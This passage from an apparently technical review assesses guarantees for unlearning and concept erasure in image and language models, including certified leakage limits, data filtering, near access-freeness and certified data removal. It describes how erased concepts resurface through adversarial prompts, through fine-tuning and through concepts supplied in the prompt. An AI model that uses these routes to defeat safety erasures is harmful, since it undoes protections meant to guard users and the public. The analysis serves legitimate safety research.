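Mansi and colleagues calculated certificates for 36 cases, covering two models, six erasure methods and three kinds of target (styles, celebrities and inappropriate content). In 32 of them, the certified limit was higher than the success rate of every search. The gap averaged 16.2 percentage points, and they take it as a sign of leakage that the searches missed. However, an upper limit can also exceed the search results because it is loose, as a limit of 100% would be.

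In the other four cases, at least one search found more leakage than the limit allows. Three of these involve MACE. For painters' styles on SD-Turbo, for example, the limit was 42.7% and a search succeeded 50.2% of the time. These results don't refute the theorem, because it covers an average over the neighbourhoods, while a search looks for the worst input anywhere. Mansi and colleagues explain that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish, far from anything a normal user would type.

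Ordinary descriptions may be just as far outside the neighbourhoods. For celebrities, the starting prompts are rewordings by Claude, Anthropic's language model, of "An image of" followed by the name, so presumably nearly all of them contain the name. For Bill Clinton, one of the ten celebrities, a short line through the embedding of "An image of Bill Clinton" is unlikely to pass near that of "the 42nd American president", and the certificate covers that phrase only if it does.

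The 138,156 text trials also came from only 600 starting prompts per concept, or about 230 trials per prompt. Mansi and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials but not different prompts. That is correct if the guarantee covers only those 600 prompts and the lines through them. The argument doesn't extend to prompts about the concept in general, just as interviewing 600 voters 230 times each reveals little more about the country than interviewing them once. For new prompts from the same source, the sample size is only guaranteed to be 600. The text margin then grows from 0.5 to 7.6 points and the image margin from 1.5 to 6.8, so the four margins add up to about 29 points instead of 4. This calculation assumes that the 600 prompts are independent, but many are rewordings of one template.

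The published limits also seem to leave out some of the classifiers' errors. On SD-Turbo the two classifiers were 94.2% and 93.1% accurate, so their errors alone should add 12.7 points to a typical limit. Yet five of the model's 18 limits are below 12.7%, and the lowest, for UCE on painters' styles, is 5.1%. The classifiers may be more accurate for styles than for other targets, but subtracting the 4-point margins from 5.1% would leave only 1.1 points for all the leakage, steering failures and classification errors.

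On SDXL-Turbo, the limit for CA (concept ablation) averages 16.8% over hate, sexual content and violence. In the worked example on that model, the terms for violence other than leakage total 57.9%. If they changed little after the edit, violence alone would bring the average to 19.3%, even if the limits for hate and sexual content were zero. Adding the classifiers' average errors would raise all four exceeded limits above the search results, but it would also loosen every limit.

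### Why a promise about every prompt conflicts with general ability

A guarantee about every prompt amounts to the $\varepsilon$-robust erasure in Wang and colleagues' overlap theorem. A simpler obstacle, whatever that theorem shows about neighbouring concepts, is that the user can put the concept into the prompt.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has learned a few features of animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If an engineer removes the tiger perfectly, the model still has the cat, along with "big" and "striped", which are needed to represent zebras. A user can then explain that a "tiger" is a big striped cat and ask questions about tigers. To prevent this, the engineer would have to remove stripes too, and the model could no longer reason about zebras.

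The argument also applies to a model that never saw a tiger, so better unlearning wouldn't help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that to prevent some kind of output, a company also needs to filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to have limits too. They report no experiments. The argument depends on the model's ability to combine features, so a promise about every prompt becomes harder to keep as models improve.

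In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but did well when the abstract was in the prompt. With the abstract, they needed only to read and reason, which are abilities the filtering was not meant to remove.

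Further training can suppress this use of the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which pushes the model's activations on an unwanted topic at right angles to their original direction. The models then resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the topic and supplied the abstract.

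It isn't clear that using supplied text should count as a failure. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, consider someone who asks a company to delete their records and later pastes one of those records into a chat, or a reader who asks about a chapter they have supplied. Both users want the model to answer, but existing unlearning methods often prevent it. Peng and colleagues used six of these methods to remove some of TOFU's invented authors, then put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for it. RMU, which had the best balance between forgetting and general ability on ordinary questions, scored below 0.05 out of 1 on this task. For one author, it produced only repeated fragments of a word.

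The proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective that keeps the edited model's answers close to the original's whenever the prompt contains the information. Averaged over three methods, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on another, while recall without the supplied text changed by only two or three percentage points. A model can therefore lose the ability to recall a fact and still use it when the prompt supplies it.

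A guarantee must therefore state whether it covers information in the prompt. For someone's private records, it probably shouldn't, since the user already has them. For hazardous knowledge the answer is less clear, because a model might help a user apply a text they don't understand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without the hazardous material, then connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

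An engineer could also give up the model's general ability. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes training a model to forget everything outside one permitted field. On four tests, a small Llama model limited to mathematics gave harmful answers 0% of the time, compared with 7% to 52.5% for the original. It also improved at school mathematics. But few customers want a chatbot that can discuss only mathematics, and 0% on four tests doesn't guarantee that every prompt will get a harmless answer. The method also has to start from a model with general knowledge. A model trained from scratch on medical examples alone didn't learn to produce even basic language.

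A guarantee that holds for each prompt might still not prevent the outcome it was meant to prevent, because people can sometimes combine several permitted outputs into a forbidden one.

### What "never trained on it" means

If prompts can reintroduce any concept, a more realistic guarantee is that the edited model contains no more information about the target than a model never trained on it. Meeting this guarantee requires such a model, or at least a clear idea of how it would behave.

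Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models without medical text. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens, then ignored those tokens during training or replaced them with a blank marker. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. These models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

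Even so, the filtered models retained some medical ability. The best one predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power. The difference is partly due to stray medical passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases.

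A model can also infer what the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models used clues scattered across their training documents to infer that an unnamed city was Paris, then used this to answer other questions. They did so unreliably, especially the smaller models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o combined separate facts about invented chatbots to infer which one had produced a piece of text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini did not. If this ability grows with model size, removing the documents that state a fact will become a less reliable way to keep a model from learning it.

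Filtering training data has a large advantage over editing a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed topic, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same unrelated fine-tuning. Similarly, ESD's erasure of celebrities stopped working after training on other faces.

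A filtered model may still learn the topic quickly later. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model trained with 97% of the documents on the programming language Rust filtered out. When the model received ordinary data again, it caught up after a few per cent of the Rust tokens that a model starting from scratch needs. This is compatible with the slow relearning that O'Brien and colleagues found, because their fine-tuning test used less than 1% as much text as their strictest filter removed. The test used 300 million tokens, while the filter removed 8.4% of the documents from 500 billion tokens of training text, or about 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length.

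Engineers can also do more than leave a topic out of training. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. The suppressed models needed substantially more medical text than the filtered ones to catch up with an unfiltered model, and they lost medical ability beyond the documents that the suppression covered. A relative guarantee therefore has to specify its reference model, because "a model that never saw the topic" could mean one that has picked up scraps of it, can infer some of the rest and would learn it quickly.

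### Near access-freeness

The best-known relative guarantee was designed for copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the released model $p$ with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular work $C$. The released model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every protected work $C$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y|x) \le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y|x)$$

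Here $k$ is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit on the released model's probability of producing a given output. Summing the inequality over all outputs that resemble $C$ shows that the same factor limits the chance of producing any of them. At 3 bits, the factor is 8. If the safe model has a 0.1% chance of producing such an output, the released model's chance is at most 0.8%. If the safe model's chance is 20%, the limit is 160%, which rules out nothing.

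The limit is therefore strict when only a model trained on the work would reproduce it from the prompt, and has no effect when any capable model would. If a user enters a whole poem and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too. Vyas and colleagues regard this as the right result, since nobody blames a word processor for pasting a text. Similarly, each feature a user adds to a description of Mickey Mouse makes the safe model more likely to draw something like him, which weakens the guarantee about the released model.

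In one version of their method, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half. They train a model on each half, giving $q_1$ and $q_2$, and release

$$p(y|x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y|x),\,q_2(y|x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An output is likely only if both models find it likely. Suppose each model reproduces a poem from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise behaves like the other. Neither poem has any probability under both models, so the released model never prints either of them. The factor in the guarantee is at most $1/Z(x)$, here 2, which is one bit.

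This works well for a long text because a model that never saw it has almost no chance of reproducing it by accident. A character is easier to match by accident. Suppose every picture of Mickey Mouse ends up in the same half of the training data. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model trained on that half draws him 99% of the time, and the other model draws something close enough to count as him 1% of the time. If the two models otherwise overlap as much as these invented figures allow, they share 1% of probability on pictures of Mickey and 1% on other pictures, so after rescaling, half of the released model's pictures show him. The guarantee holds exactly, with a factor of 50 and a safe chance of 1%, but a company could hardly claim to have erased the character.

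Vyas and colleagues define $C$ as a single work because copyright doesn't protect styles or ideas, so their guarantee doesn't cover a concept such as a painter's style. The developer also chooses the safe model. One suggestion is to train it only on data from before the work existed, which for Mickey Mouse would mean material from before 1928.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still copy whole works. In one proof, $k$ may differ between prompts, and the model returns a protected book word for word when a user describes only the book's ideas, as in a request for rhyming advice about getting through life. This prompt is indirect, like the descriptions in the image tests. In the other proof, $k$ is fixed at any value, however small, and the user can send many prompts. Each answer can reveal up to $k$ bits of the training data, and enough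 answers reveal all of it. Cohen built both models to exploit gaps in the definition, so the proofs don't show that ordinary models behave this way. But they do show that a guarantee must cover repeated use as well as single prompts.

Cohen also summarises other critics, some of whom doubt that anyone could remove enough duplicates from a large dataset for the method to work. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that the law doesn't excuse copying from one source just because the same text was available from another.

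Cohen proposes an alternative guarantee for careful users. If a user would copy with probability at most $\beta$ when using a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it (a "clean room"), then they should copy with probability at most $\kappa$ when using the real model. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single example, achieves this with $\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon}\beta N$, where $N$ is the number of protected works to which the data gives access and $\varepsilon$ measures how much influence remains. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a clean-room risk of at most about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million for this case, apparently without the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$.) The theorem also requires that at most one training item derives from each protected work, which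 fails for any famous character because thousands of items derive from the same work.

### Certified data removal

The strongest guarantees that researchers can prove concern training examples. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start with a model trained on a dataset $D$ and a request to remove some of its examples, $D_f$. Their guarantee compares the unlearned weights $\theta_{\text{unl}}$ with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ from a procedure that never used $D_f$. For any set $O$ of possible weights,

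$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{unl}} \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_{\text{ref}} \in O] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tiny $\delta$, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

To achieve this, Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune the model on the remaining data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise at every step. The limits keep models trained with and without the deleted examples similar, and the noise hides the remaining difference. If the learning rate is small enough, taking more steps reduces the noise needed at each one.

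This promise concerns the weights, so it covers not only prompts but anything a person later does with those weights, including fine-tuning and tests such as SAE-Audit that change the model's activations. Its scope is also easy to state, because $D_f$ is a list. But that list contains examples, and Koloskova and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from removing topics such as Harry Potter. A certificate could therefore be valid for a model that, like CommonCanvas, still draws Mickey Mouse.

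One might expect a certificate for a concept to be easier in a model that stores concepts separately. Topic models come close to this. They are simple language models that describe each document as a mixture of topics, each with its own list of word probabilities. Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, prove that their method can remove documents from such a model almost as if it had never seen them. (They are a different team from EMMA's.) Even here the guarantee is about documents, and it limits how many an engineer can remove without harming the model. With $m$ documents, $r$ topics and a vocabulary of $n$ words, the limit is roughly

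$$\frac{m}{r^2\sqrt{nr}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 topics and 10,000 words, that is about one document in 32,000. An average topic accounts for a tenth of the text, so removing every document about it would exceed the limit several thousand times over.
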